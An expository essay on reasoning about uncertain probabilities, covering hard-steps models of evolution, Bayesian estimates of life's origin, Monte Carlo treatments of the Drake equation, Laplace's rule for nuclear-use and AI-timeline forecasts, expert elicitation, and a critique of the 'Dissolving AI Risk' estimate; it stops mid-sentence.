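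*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail a reason for doubt that the physicist Brandon Carter gave in 1983. Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if conditions stayed good for ever, and compared this with the ten billion years for which the Sun burns steadily. If evolution usually needed far less time than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually needed about five billion years, as it did here, its pace would match the life of a star only by coincidence, since Carter thought the two were unrelated. He settled on the third possibility, that evolution usually needs far longer than the Sun lasts, so most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to produce them late.

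He supposed that our evolution had passed through a small number of "hard" steps, which his later article *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that were unlikely to happen in the time available. Watson (2025) explains in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that, on planets where all n hard steps happen in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and step m happens, on average, m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and our evolution took five hard steps, the average date of the first is about 900 million years in. So if the origin of life was the first hard step, observers would usually find that life began early on their planet, however improbable its origin was.

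Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence the early date provides once this selection effect is taken into account. They treated the origin of life as an event with a constant chance per unit of time, λ, like the decay of an atom. Life emerged within a time Δt₁ after Earth became suitable. For anyone to be here now to ask about it, life had to emerge within some longer time, Δt₂. Among planets with observers, the probability of so early a start is

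(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

When λ is large, the numerator and denominator are both close to 1, and so is the ratio. As λ becomes small, the ratio approaches Δt₁/Δt₂. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, Δt₁ is 0.2 billion years and Δt₂ is 3 billion, so an early start is 15 times more probable if life begins easily than if it almost never does. The factor is 15 whether life begins once every thousand billion years on a planet like Earth or only about once in the observable universe. In their conservative cases, one of which assumes that observers take at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, the factor is only 1.1.

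A factor of at most 15 cannot outweigh a strong prior. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors on λ, with values up to 1,000 per billion years. If λ is below 1, life would take more than a billion years to begin on average. The probability of this is 0.1% under a uniform prior on λ, 99.9% under a uniform prior on the average waiting time (1/λ), and 50% under a log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000. In the optimistic case, taking life's early start into account leaves the 0.1% close to zero and the 99.9% above 99%, but lowers the 50% to about 12%. That last figure depends on the prior's lower limit. With a limit of 10⁻²² instead of 0.001, Spiegel and Turner's formula gives roughly 40%.

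An earlier and much more confident result also depended on the prior. In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of life beginning within a billion years on an Earth-like planet is above 13%. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, reworked the problem and found the early date of life on Earth far from conclusive. Spiegel and Turner traced the 13% to a uniform prior that Lineweaver and Davis had used without saying so. *From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (2026), a factor product for life on planets that formed around compact objects in the early universe, still quotes the figure as what follows if Earth is typical. It adds that Earth is a single case subject to selection, so the data give no lower limit.

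### Odds that do not depend on the prior

Kipping tried to avoid the dispute over priors by comparing only two extreme hypotheses, that life begins quickly on an Earth-like planet and that it hardly ever begins in the time available. He also treated the pace of evolution from the first life to observers as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner had fixed it. The odds in favour of a quick start are lowest when observers evolve very slowly, and in that case a simple formula gives the odds.

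Let T be the length of time for which Earth can support observers, and t the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. If life begins at once and observers evolve slowly, they are equally likely to arrive at any point in T, and the chance that they arrive within a particular stretch of length t is t/T. If both steps are slow, all pairs of dates that fit into T are equally likely. Drawn on a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and the pairs that match Earth's record fill a square of area t², so the chance is 2t²/T². Dividing the one by the other gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of a quick start. With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds depend on which evidence of early life one accepts. (For the youngest evidence the square sticks out of the triangle slightly, which Kipping corrects for.)

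| Earliest evidence accepted | Billions of years ago | Odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, western Australia | 3.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered fossil mats, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic date for the common ancestor of all life | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Kipping reports that the odds in favor of rapid abiogenesis stay above 10 to 1, which statisticians often call strong evidence, whatever one assumes about how long Earth will remain habitable. He warns that the date of the common ancestor is new and may not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare. He had earlier found odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun.

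These odds do not depend on anyone's prior for the rates, but the probability of a quick start still does. Odds of 13 to 1 raise a prior of 50% to 93%, but they raise a prior of one in a thousand only to 1.3%. The odds depend on Kipping's choice to treat everything between the first cell and the first astronomer as a single step. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, by similar reasoning the 2 in the formula becomes a 5, and the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

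### Does our own existence count?

Daniel Whitmire rejects Carter's starting point. Carter held that we were bound to find life on our own planet, so finding it has a probability of 1 whether life begins easily or almost never, and we learn nothing from it. Whitmire objects that by this reasoning no known fact could ever be evidence (summarised in Baak and Snoek, 2026, *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*). When a coin has landed heads ten times, we still ask how probable that was beforehand, which is 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin with two heads. Whitmire likewise asks how probable life on Earth was before it began. Assuming equal priors, *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) gives a probability above 91% that life typically begins in much less time than a planet stays habitable.

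The analogy leaves out how we came to be looking at this coin. If a million people each toss a fair coin ten times and only those who get ten heads are allowed to speak, nearly a thousand will speak, and none of them should conclude that their coin has two heads. Similarly, suppose there are a million suitable planets, and observers arise on either one in ten of them or one in 10,000. Finding observers on a planet we had picked in advance would favour the higher figure by 1,000 to 1. But if we know only that observers exist somewhere, that favours neither figure, because both make it practically certain.

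Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, formalise this second way of thinking. They imagine an observer, Alice, whose evidence includes everything she remembers. The chance that an observer exactly like her exists is proportional to the number of observers, M. If Alice stopped there and had a log-uniform prior on the rate at which life begins on suitable sites, she would conclude from her own existence, without any astronomy, that the rate is almost certainly above one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think that conclusion is inappropriate, so they multiply by 1/M, the chance that Alice, of all the observers, is the one whose evidence we are examining. M cancels, leaving the probability that the universe contains any observers, so Alice can rule out only rates so low that nobody would exist.

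Brewer and colleagues add the dates and find that Kipping's likelihood is compatible with Brewer's own from 2008. The two differ in how much of Earth's record the estimator has already allowed for in the prior. In Brewer's version, if life began half a billion years after Earth formed, that date is only about three times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under an arbitrarily low one.

Whitmire's argument constrains fl only weakly if estimators count all the places where we might have arisen. Baak and Snoek accept the argument and apply it to the whole observable universe. Because at least one civilisation exists, they exclude any version of the Drake equation that gives less than a 5% chance of at least one, which means an average below 0.051 civilisations in the universe, or 8 × 10⁻¹³ per galaxy. This limit removes the most extreme values and greatly raises their estimate of the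 probability of life elsewhere in the universe, but fl can still be tiny.

### Were the later steps hard?

The selection effect is strongest if evolution after the first cell was slow and chancy, a premise that Mills and colleagues question. The usual candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Biologists suspect that these events were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why each seems unique. Rival lineages may have died out without a trace. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available living space, or changed the planet in a way that prevented others from repeating its success. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, after which life could no longer begin.

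They give an example of how easily the evidence of a second origin could disappear. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a photosynthetic organelle only once, more than a billion years ago. They later recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have identified them as a separate case.

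Mills and colleagues propose that humans came late because Earth took billions of years to become fit for them, though they do not claim to have falsified Carter's model. Their proposal makes intelligence more probable, but it does not automatically make life's early start better evidence. If life needed billions of years to fill the air with oxygen, it had to begin early for us to be here now, so the selection effect remains. This is the situation in Spiegel and Turner's conservative case with a long evolution, where the factor was 1.1.

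Watson defends hard steps but accepts that the environment imposed long delays. He treats oxygen-producing photosynthesis and perhaps complex cells as improbable events whose effects took hundreds of millions of years to develop. With the delays included, his model suggests two or three hard steps on the way to humans, and he thinks the origin of life may not be one of them. Telescopes could test his prediction that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like ours.

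Discovering an independent origin of life would improve the estimate of fl more than any of this reanalysis. Spiegel and Turner point out that we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but that planet did not have to be near a second one. If microbes on Mars were unrelated to those on Earth, no selection effect would weaken the evidence, and very low rates of life arising would become much less probable.

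### Counting the years in which nothing happened

Some unmeasured factors concern events that could have happened many times but never did. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Counting each calendar year from 1946 to 2026 as a trial gives 81 trials and no event. The observed frequency is therefore zero, which is not a reasonable estimate of the probability for next year.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a better answer. Start with a uniform prior on p, the unknown chance of the event in each trial. After s events in n trials, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The probability of an event in the next trial is the average of p under the posterior:

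∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When s is zero, a picture gives the same result. Drop a marker at a random place on a line, then throw darts at the line at random, and count a throw as an event if it lands to the left of the marker. If n darts have all landed to the right, the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The next dart counts as an event only if it is the leftmost of n + 2 points, and since any of them is equally likely to be leftmost, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

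For 81 years without nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or 1.2%, for the next year. The Jeffreys prior gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Haldane's prior gives s/n, which is zero. Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record, while Jeffreys adds half of each and Haldane adds none. When the real record contains no events, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary ones, so 81 years of data cannot show whether 1.2% or 0.6% is the better estimate. The data do rule out much higher figures. If the chance had been 10% every year, the probability of 81 years without nuclear use would have been about 1 in 5,000.

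The shorter the record, the more the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. If the estimator counts days instead of years, there have been 29,585 trials, and Laplace's rule still gives about 1.2% for the next 365 days. But at the start of the record, the rule puts the chance of nuclear use in 1946 at 50% with years as trials and 99.7% with days. Neither would have been a sensible estimate on 1 January 1946.

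Counting crises instead of years is a bigger change. Suppose a historian lists 20 confrontations since 1945 in which a government might have used nuclear weapons but did not. Laplace's rule gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of nuclear use in the next one. At the old rate of about one crisis every four years, this averages 1.1% a year, close to the earlier answer. But the estimate is now about 4.5% for a year with a crisis and near zero for a year without one, and the average rises if crises become more frequent. Counting calendar years treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as any quiet year.

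Tom Davidson faced both difficulties when he adapted Laplace's rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence, a program that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, will arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) identified severe problems with applying the rule directly. Suppose each calendar year is a trial, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. There were then 65 failures by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a probability of about 20% for success by 2036. One problem is that the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in 1956.

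Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains that Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability of success on the first trial directly, then lower it with each failure. If the first trial had one chance in 100, the estimated probability of success by 2036 is about 9%. With one chance in 1,000, it is 1.5%. Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. The method still relies on judgement, but makes that judgement visible to readers. It is also unclear what counts as the first trial at such an invention, since work on computing began before 1956 and much of what came soon after was not a serious attempt. A year in which companies spend billions on AI is also hardly the same kind of trial as a year in which a few professors worked on it.

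All versions of the rule assume that the chance is constant and that the trials are similar. They can support a rough yearly rate for an event that has had many similar opportunities to happen. They don't help with a new kind of danger, which has no record, and they mislead about events that would have left nobody to record them. Human extinction is an example, because any surviving historian would count zero past extinctions, however likely extinction had been in each century.

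### Asking experts for a range

When a factor can't be estimated by counting, organisations ask people who know the subject. Unlike a survey, a formal expert elicitation follows a written procedure meant to reduce known biases. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety Authority's version, in which the organisers choose experts, obtain probability judgements from each, combine or reconcile the judgements, and show the experts the resulting distribution. The guidance lists the procedure's main strength as producing a full distribution and its main weakness as the time and money it takes.

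Organisers ask for ranges in several ways. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which set out to recruit 20 clinicians and 20 people from policy organisations, asked each expert for a most likely value, because people find that easier to state than a mean or a median. It then asked for a range that the expert was 80% sure contained the truth. In *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, experts drew an ellipse on a scale from 0 to 1. The ends marked their lowest and highest estimates, and a point inside marked their best one. They then said how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lay inside the ellipse. An analyst can rescale such ranges to a common confidence level. For example, if an expert's best estimate is 0.3 and they are 60% confident in a range of 0.2 to 0.5, a simple proportional rule widens the range to 0.15 to 0.6 for 90% confidence.

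Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that for some experts a range they call 90% certain has less than a 10% chance of containing the true value, while for others the chance is 90%. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* lists reasons. People start from an irrelevant number and stay near it, rely on cases that come easily to mind, are swayed by their feelings about the consequences, and look for information that supports what they already think. Someone who starts from a best guess and adjusts outwards will tend to stop too soon. Experts also face social pressure to give narrow ranges, since they have a reputation for knowing and a wide range can look like ignorance. Choosing the most eminent people does not avoid the problem, because in many fields years of experience, qualifications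 and colleagues' recommendations have shown no correlation with the quality of a person's judgements under uncertainty.

Overconfidence can be partly remedied. *Health Opportunity Costs* uses 80% ranges because these usually show less overconfidence. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* compared experts' estimates about New Zealand bays before and after a workshop, and found that they gave wider ranges after the discussion. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of thinking about the question twice, and the experts' closer agreement afterwards may reflect one another's influence rather than better knowledge. Another remedy is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, as in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*.

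Another attempt was prompted by experts' poor record of forecasting the cost and performance of technologies, where outcomes have too often fallen outside the forecast ranges. Its designers suspected that engineers think mostly about the technology and too little about its surroundings. They went back and forth between technical specialists and people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread, combining their judgements. They also ran a pilot study to make forecasters think systematically about influences from outside the technology. They suggested that the approach might improve forecasts, but did not yet have evidence that it does.

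Elicitation works best where experts have seen many related cases, such as past changes in food prices. There are none for fl. Suppose one chemist puts the chance that life begins readily on planets like the early Earth at 30%, and another puts it at 1%. If both accept Kipping's odds of 13 to 1, their estimates rise to 85% and 12%. If they prefer the factor of 1.1 from Spiegel and Turner's conservative case, their estimates hardly change. Even careful interviews could not establish which chemist had the better starting estimate.

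A careful elicitation can show what informed people believe and how far they disagree, but their average should not be treated as a measurement. An estimator who needs fl for a factor product should therefore carry the whole spread through the calculation, as Sandberg and colleagues did with a distribution for the origin of life that covers many orders of magnitude. By contrast, the historical record supports a range from about half a percent to a little over one percent for nuclear use next year, provided that next year resembles the past 81.

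## Multiplying factors that are uncertain

An estimator who has a distribution for each factor can multiply the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the product, repeating this many thousands of times. The recorded products form a distribution for the answer.

Sandberg and colleagues applied this method to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation at each one seems to guarantee that others exist, yet nobody has found a sign of any. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes largely from using a single value for each factor in the Drake equation.

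### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

They begin with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The natural point estimate for each is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

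When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random instead, 21% of the draws gave an empty galaxy. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounted for most of that average. Half of the draws gave fewer than nine civilisations, and about a quarter gave fewer than one. No single factor has to be extremely small for this to happen. If three of the nine are 0.02 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.8.

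The result depends on the nine unknown values being the same for every star. If each star had its own nine values, drawn independently, the differences between stars would average out and the chance of an empty galaxy would go back to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The range from 0 to 0.2 describes our uncertainty about a single set of nine values, so if we have guessed one of them too high, we have guessed it too high for all 100 billion stars.

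### The Drake equation with distributions

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave six of the seven factors log-uniform distributions, with limits taken from astronomy or from the published estimates. The exception is fl, the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Like Spiegel and Turner, they treated the origin of life as an event with a constant rate. If λ is the number of origins per year in each unit of volume of suitable material, V the volume of that material on a planet and t the number of years available, then λVt is the expected number of origins per planet, and the chance of at least one is

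fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

When λVt is 1, fl is 63%. When it is 100, life is practically certain, and when it is a billionth, fl is about a billionth.

Sandberg and colleagues think that nobody knows λVt to within 200 orders of magnitude. The time available accounts for only about three of these, because life might have been able to start at any point in 10 billion years or only during a phase of 10 million years. The volume accounts for at least 20, because life may have been able to start anywhere in an ocean or only in thin films near a heat source where the right chemicals had become concentrated.

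Most of the uncertainty is in the rate at which life begins. If life needed a long molecule to come together by chance, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the molecule's length, so even modest uncertainty about the length makes the time enormously uncertain. Proteins, for comparison, would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to fold by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected the ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began.

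They represented all this with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on the logarithm of λVt. Its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so the range within two standard deviations of the median spans all 200. They put the median at one origin per planet, a high figure that makes their argument harder to make. The medians and means below follow from their distributions.

| Factor | Distribution | Median | Mean |
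|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 a year | 10 | 21 |
| fp | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ne | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| fl | 1 − e^(−λVt), with λVt log-normal | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| fi | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| fc | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| L | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years | 1 million | 540 million |

Multiplying the seven medians gives 2,000 civilisations, and multiplying the seven means gives about 28 million. The simulation gave a mean of 27 million, but its median was only 0.32. N was below 1 in 52% of the draws, which Sandberg and colleagues take as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. It was below 10⁻¹⁰ in 38%, which they take as the chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

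The median of the product is so far below the product of the medians because fl is very likely to be close to either 0 or 1. Under this distribution there is about a 43% chance that life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in a billion and a 48% chance that it begins on practically all of them, which leaves 9% for everything in between. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog review that welcomed the paper, God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but an empty universe should puzzle nobody, because it only means that the coin landed tails.

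*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) reaches a similar split by starting from the ratio between the rate at which civilisations appear and the rate at which they die out. If that ratio is log-uniform over a huge range, the universe is probably either nearly empty or nearly full, because anything in between requires the two rates to happen to be close to each other. A full universe does not fit what astronomers see, so people who expect to find a moderate number of civilisations are assuming that the ratio falls in this narrow band. But the argument has the same weakness as any that uses a log-uniform prior, because the probability of falling in the band depends on how wide the range is.

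Sandberg and colleagues also did the calculation using values that other authors had published for each factor, instead of their own distributions. They drew one value per factor at random, multiplied them to get N, and repeated this many times. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with 30% below 1 and 10% below 10⁻¹⁰. To see how much these figures depended on which published estimates were in the collection, they repeated the calculation on random resamples of it. The share below 1 ranged from 27% to 52%, and the share below 10⁻¹⁰ ranged from 0.2% to 20%.

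Mixing authors in this way can count one obstacle twice. An author who thinks few planets have the right conditions may put that doubt into ne and give fl a high value, while another may put it into fl and give ne a high value. A random draw can then combine the first author's low ne with the second's low fl, which gives a more pessimistic result than either author's own estimate.

### What the silence adds

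These probabilities describe what someone should have expected before anyone searched the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then used Bayes' rule in four ways to account for the failure to find anybody.

| Evidence | Mean N | Median N | Alone in galaxy | Alone in observable universe | Median fl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% | 0.64 |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% | 0.09 |
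| None within 18 parsecs (59 light-years) | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No civilisation that uses a whole galaxy's energy | 19 million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 0.07 | 10⁻³⁴ | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ |

Listening for signals from 1,000 stars changes the estimate little, because the galaxy has 300 billion. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence. By most published estimates, a spacefaring civilisation would need around 10 million years to spread across the galaxy. That is short compared with the galaxy's age, so even a single early civilisation would have had time to reach us.

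The 99.6% therefore depends on the assumption that spreading between stars is possible and that somebody would do it. Sandberg and colleagues allow for the chance that we would fail to see other civilisations however many there were. A 10% chance of this lowers the 99.6% to roughly 91%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 68%. The row on galaxy-wide energy use already includes a similar doubt. Sandberg and colleagues gave civilisations that use energy on that scale only a 50% chance of being possible, so not seeing any can at most halve the odds that the galaxy is crowded.

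The last column is relevant to an old worry, that we detect no other civilisations because civilisations soon destroy themselves, and that ours will too. In these calculations, detecting none lowers the median of fl by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median of L, the time civilisations last, by no more than about half. The factor we knew least about falls most because its prior gives the most probability to very low values. Our failure to detect other civilisations is therefore only weak evidence that ours will soon destroy itself. Sandberg and colleagues note that this would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about life and intelligence to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc turned out to be radically uncertain.

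### How much rests on the origin of life

The most common objection is that a single very wide distribution produces the result. Sandberg and colleagues make much the same point in defending their result. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value and kept only the uncertainty in fl, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, they still got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The result is much weaker without that uncertainty. If life began on every suitable planet, their other six distributions would give only about a 10% chance of N below 1 and no chance of N below 10⁻¹⁰.

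Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the simulation and tried several versions of fl.

| Treatment of fl | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, as published | 0.32 | 52% |
| Lumina, log-normal λVt | 1.8 | 48% |
| Lumina, separate log-uniform λ, V and t | 10⁻⁶⁶ | 84% |
| Lumina, beta distribution with mean 9% | 170 | 23% |
| Lumina, fixed at 16% | 500 | 17% |

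The 84% comes from a version in which λ runs from 10⁻¹⁸⁸ to 10¹⁵, so most of its range makes life practically impossible. Lumina could not tell which version had produced each published result, because the numbers in the text fit the log-normal version better and one of the graphs fits the other version.

The gap between 52% and 48% probably comes from a confusion of units. In Lumina's version, the middle half of the draws runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴ origins per planet. That range matches a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude instead of 50. Baak and Snoek also got 48% for the galaxy when they repeated the calculation, and 26% for the observable universe, where the original has 38%. The narrower spread accounts for both of their figures. Reducing the widest factor's uncertainty from 50 orders of magnitude to 22 has little effect on the figure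 for the galaxy but a larger effect on the figure for the universe.

Lumina thought even its own narrower spread was implausibly wide. One of its replacements, the beta distribution, puts fl between about 0.5% and 26% with 90% probability. The chance that N is below 1 is then 23%, less than half the published figure but still far too high for an empty galaxy to count as a paradox.

One critic went further and changed most of the inputs. With fl log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, up to 100 habitable worlds per system (to allow for moons) and civilisations that are easier to detect, the probability that we are alone came to about 6% for the galaxy and practically zero for the observable universe. Changing only fl gives about 20% for the galaxy, so the drop from 20% to 6% comes from more optimistic values for the other inputs. The probability for the universe is practically zero because fl cannot go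 below 0.01. With that minimum, the lowest N that the original distributions of the other factors allow is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times too high for us to be alone in the universe.

The conclusion then depends on whether there are grounds for a lower bound. The critic relied partly on Lineweaver and Davis's 13%, but their uniform prior gave values below 0.01 only a 1% chance even before they took life's early start into account. Sandberg and colleagues' result would also hold under much more optimistic assumptions about life. Raising the median of λVt by 10 orders of magnitude would reduce the chance that N is below 1 only from 52% to about 45%.

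A fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so every added doubt stretches the distribution downwards. Another complaint is that this makes the method favour low answers, but the asymmetry does not by itself make the method wrong. The silence is a paradox only for someone who can rule out very low values for every factor, and the simulation shows what follows if they cannot.

The critic was right about one misuse of it, though. Sandberg and colleagues cite the possibility of alternative genetic systems as a reason for uncertainty. Some of those systems might be dead ends, which is a reason to widen the distribution downwards, but each is also another way for life to begin, which can only raise λ.

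The same critic also traced six of the lowest fl and fi values in the calculation from published values to their sources and found that four did not match. One was the chance that a particular length of genetic material would form at random, which its author had not offered as the share of planets with life. Another came from an argument based on the absence of alien probes, so anyone who starts from it and then updates on the silence counts the silence twice. These errors matter most for the 10% chance that we are alone in the universe, because the resampling showed that this figure depends on a few very low values.

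Baak and Snoek also applied their lower limit on N, which they derive from our own existence, to this distribution. The limit removes about a quarter of it. The chance that N is below 1 falls from 48% to 32% for the galaxy and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. With the full 50 orders of magnitude, the same limit would leave a chance of about 23% for the galaxy, lower than 32% because more of the distribution lies below the limit. Even with the limit, the chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty remains substantial.

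A galaxy can also contain many civilisations and still be silent. The critic's preferred inputs give a median of about 10,000 civilisations. Roughly 2 million stars, or one in 140,000 of the galaxy's total, lie within 500 light-years of us, so with 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy we should expect only 0.07 civilisations within that distance.

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) built a simulation around this point. Each simulated habitable planet moves at random through four stages, from no life to signalling between stars, and can fall back. Earth has been listening for 65 years and can detect any civilisation signalling within 500 light-years, a range they consider generous. They drew the average time life takes to begin from a log-uniform distribution with a maximum of 10 billion years, so life in their model is never as rare as it can be in the model of Sandberg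 and colleagues. Across 100,000 sets of values, the median chance that a signal would have reached us by now was under 42%, and under 6% if planets typically take about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, as Earth did.

Spahn and Teufl call their ranges arbitrary, and small changes can greatly affect the result. In a worked example with a 500 light-year range, the chance of contact was 23%. Cutting the probability that an advanced stage collapses from 0.1 to 0.01 made contact close to certain. Then also cutting the average signalling period from 1,000 years to 100 lowered the chance to below about 43%.

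### Many sites or a single event

The spread of our uncertainty has such a large effect on estimates for the galaxy because the galaxy has so many stars. Let p be the unknown chance of some event at each site, the same at every site, and let n be the number of sites. If we knew p, the chance that nothing happens anywhere would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Since we don't, our chance is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the distribution for p. When n is large, nearly all of this average comes from low values of p. When n is 1, the average is 1 minus the average of p, so the spread makes no difference. For example, a danger known to have a 10% chance of occurring and one whose chance is equally likely to be 0 or 20% are equally probable if each has only one opportunity to occur.

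The average of a product is easy to find when the factors are independent. Suppose X takes the values x with probabilities P(x), and Y takes the values y with probabilities P(y). Independence means that the pair x and y has probability P(x)P(y), so the average of XY is

Σ Σ x y P(x) P(y) = (Σ x P(x)) × (Σ y P(y))

The mean of the product is the product of the means, so the seven means in the Drake table multiply to almost exactly the mean from the simulation.

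Suppose an event requires passing two stages, and the chance of passing each stage is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, so the probability of the event is 25%. In 400 such cases, 100 for each combination, we would expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 events. The median product is 0.09, and the true chance is 9% or less three times out of four, but anyone who offered odds based on 9% would lose money on average.

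Suppose 100 sites share the same unknown chance. The spread, which did not matter for one event, now greatly changes the probability that nothing happens at any site. Using the mean as a point estimate gives 0.75¹⁰⁰, about three in ten trillion. Including the spread gives 9%, nearly all of it from the case where both chances are 0.1.

The same rule applies to Spahn and Teufl's figures. A signal either has or has not reached Earth, so the probability that one has, under their assumptions, is the mean chance of contact across all the sets of values. They report the median, which could be well above or below the mean.

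### A single catastrophe

The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* takes its title and method from Sandberg and colleagues and applies the method to an event that can happen only once. The writer entered it in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 15% and would have treated an estimate of 3% as a reason to change its plans significantly. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%.

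The figure comes from a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They gave probabilities for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that people build artificial general intelligence. The averages for the stages were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave 23% on average.

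The writer then drew one respondent's answer for each stage at random, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the products' odds, converted back to a probability.

Under the rule for single events, the probability implied by these draws is their ordinary mean, 9.65%. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the six sets of answers gives 9.74% without a simulation, and sampling noise and a few missing answers explain the difference. The 18.7% is higher because the averages reported for the six stages are themselves geometric means of odds, which give more weight to answers close to 100%. In the two-stage example, the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5% for an event that happens 25% of the time. The essay is therefore wrong to present 1.6% as the best estimate of the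 risk, and an estimate near 10% gave the Future Fund little reason to change its plans.

The essay makes a better point when it recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is very small or very large, because they would act differently in the two cases. The mean does not show this difference. A risk known to be 10% and a risk that may be 1% or 50% can have the same mean, but research can help only with the second. The essay recommends studying especially whether people could contain a hostile system, where experts and non-experts disagreed most. This advice holds whether the mean is 1.6% or 10%.

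### Correlated factors

All these calculations draw each factor separately, as if learning one would tell us nothing about the others. When that is false, the rule for the mean gains a term:

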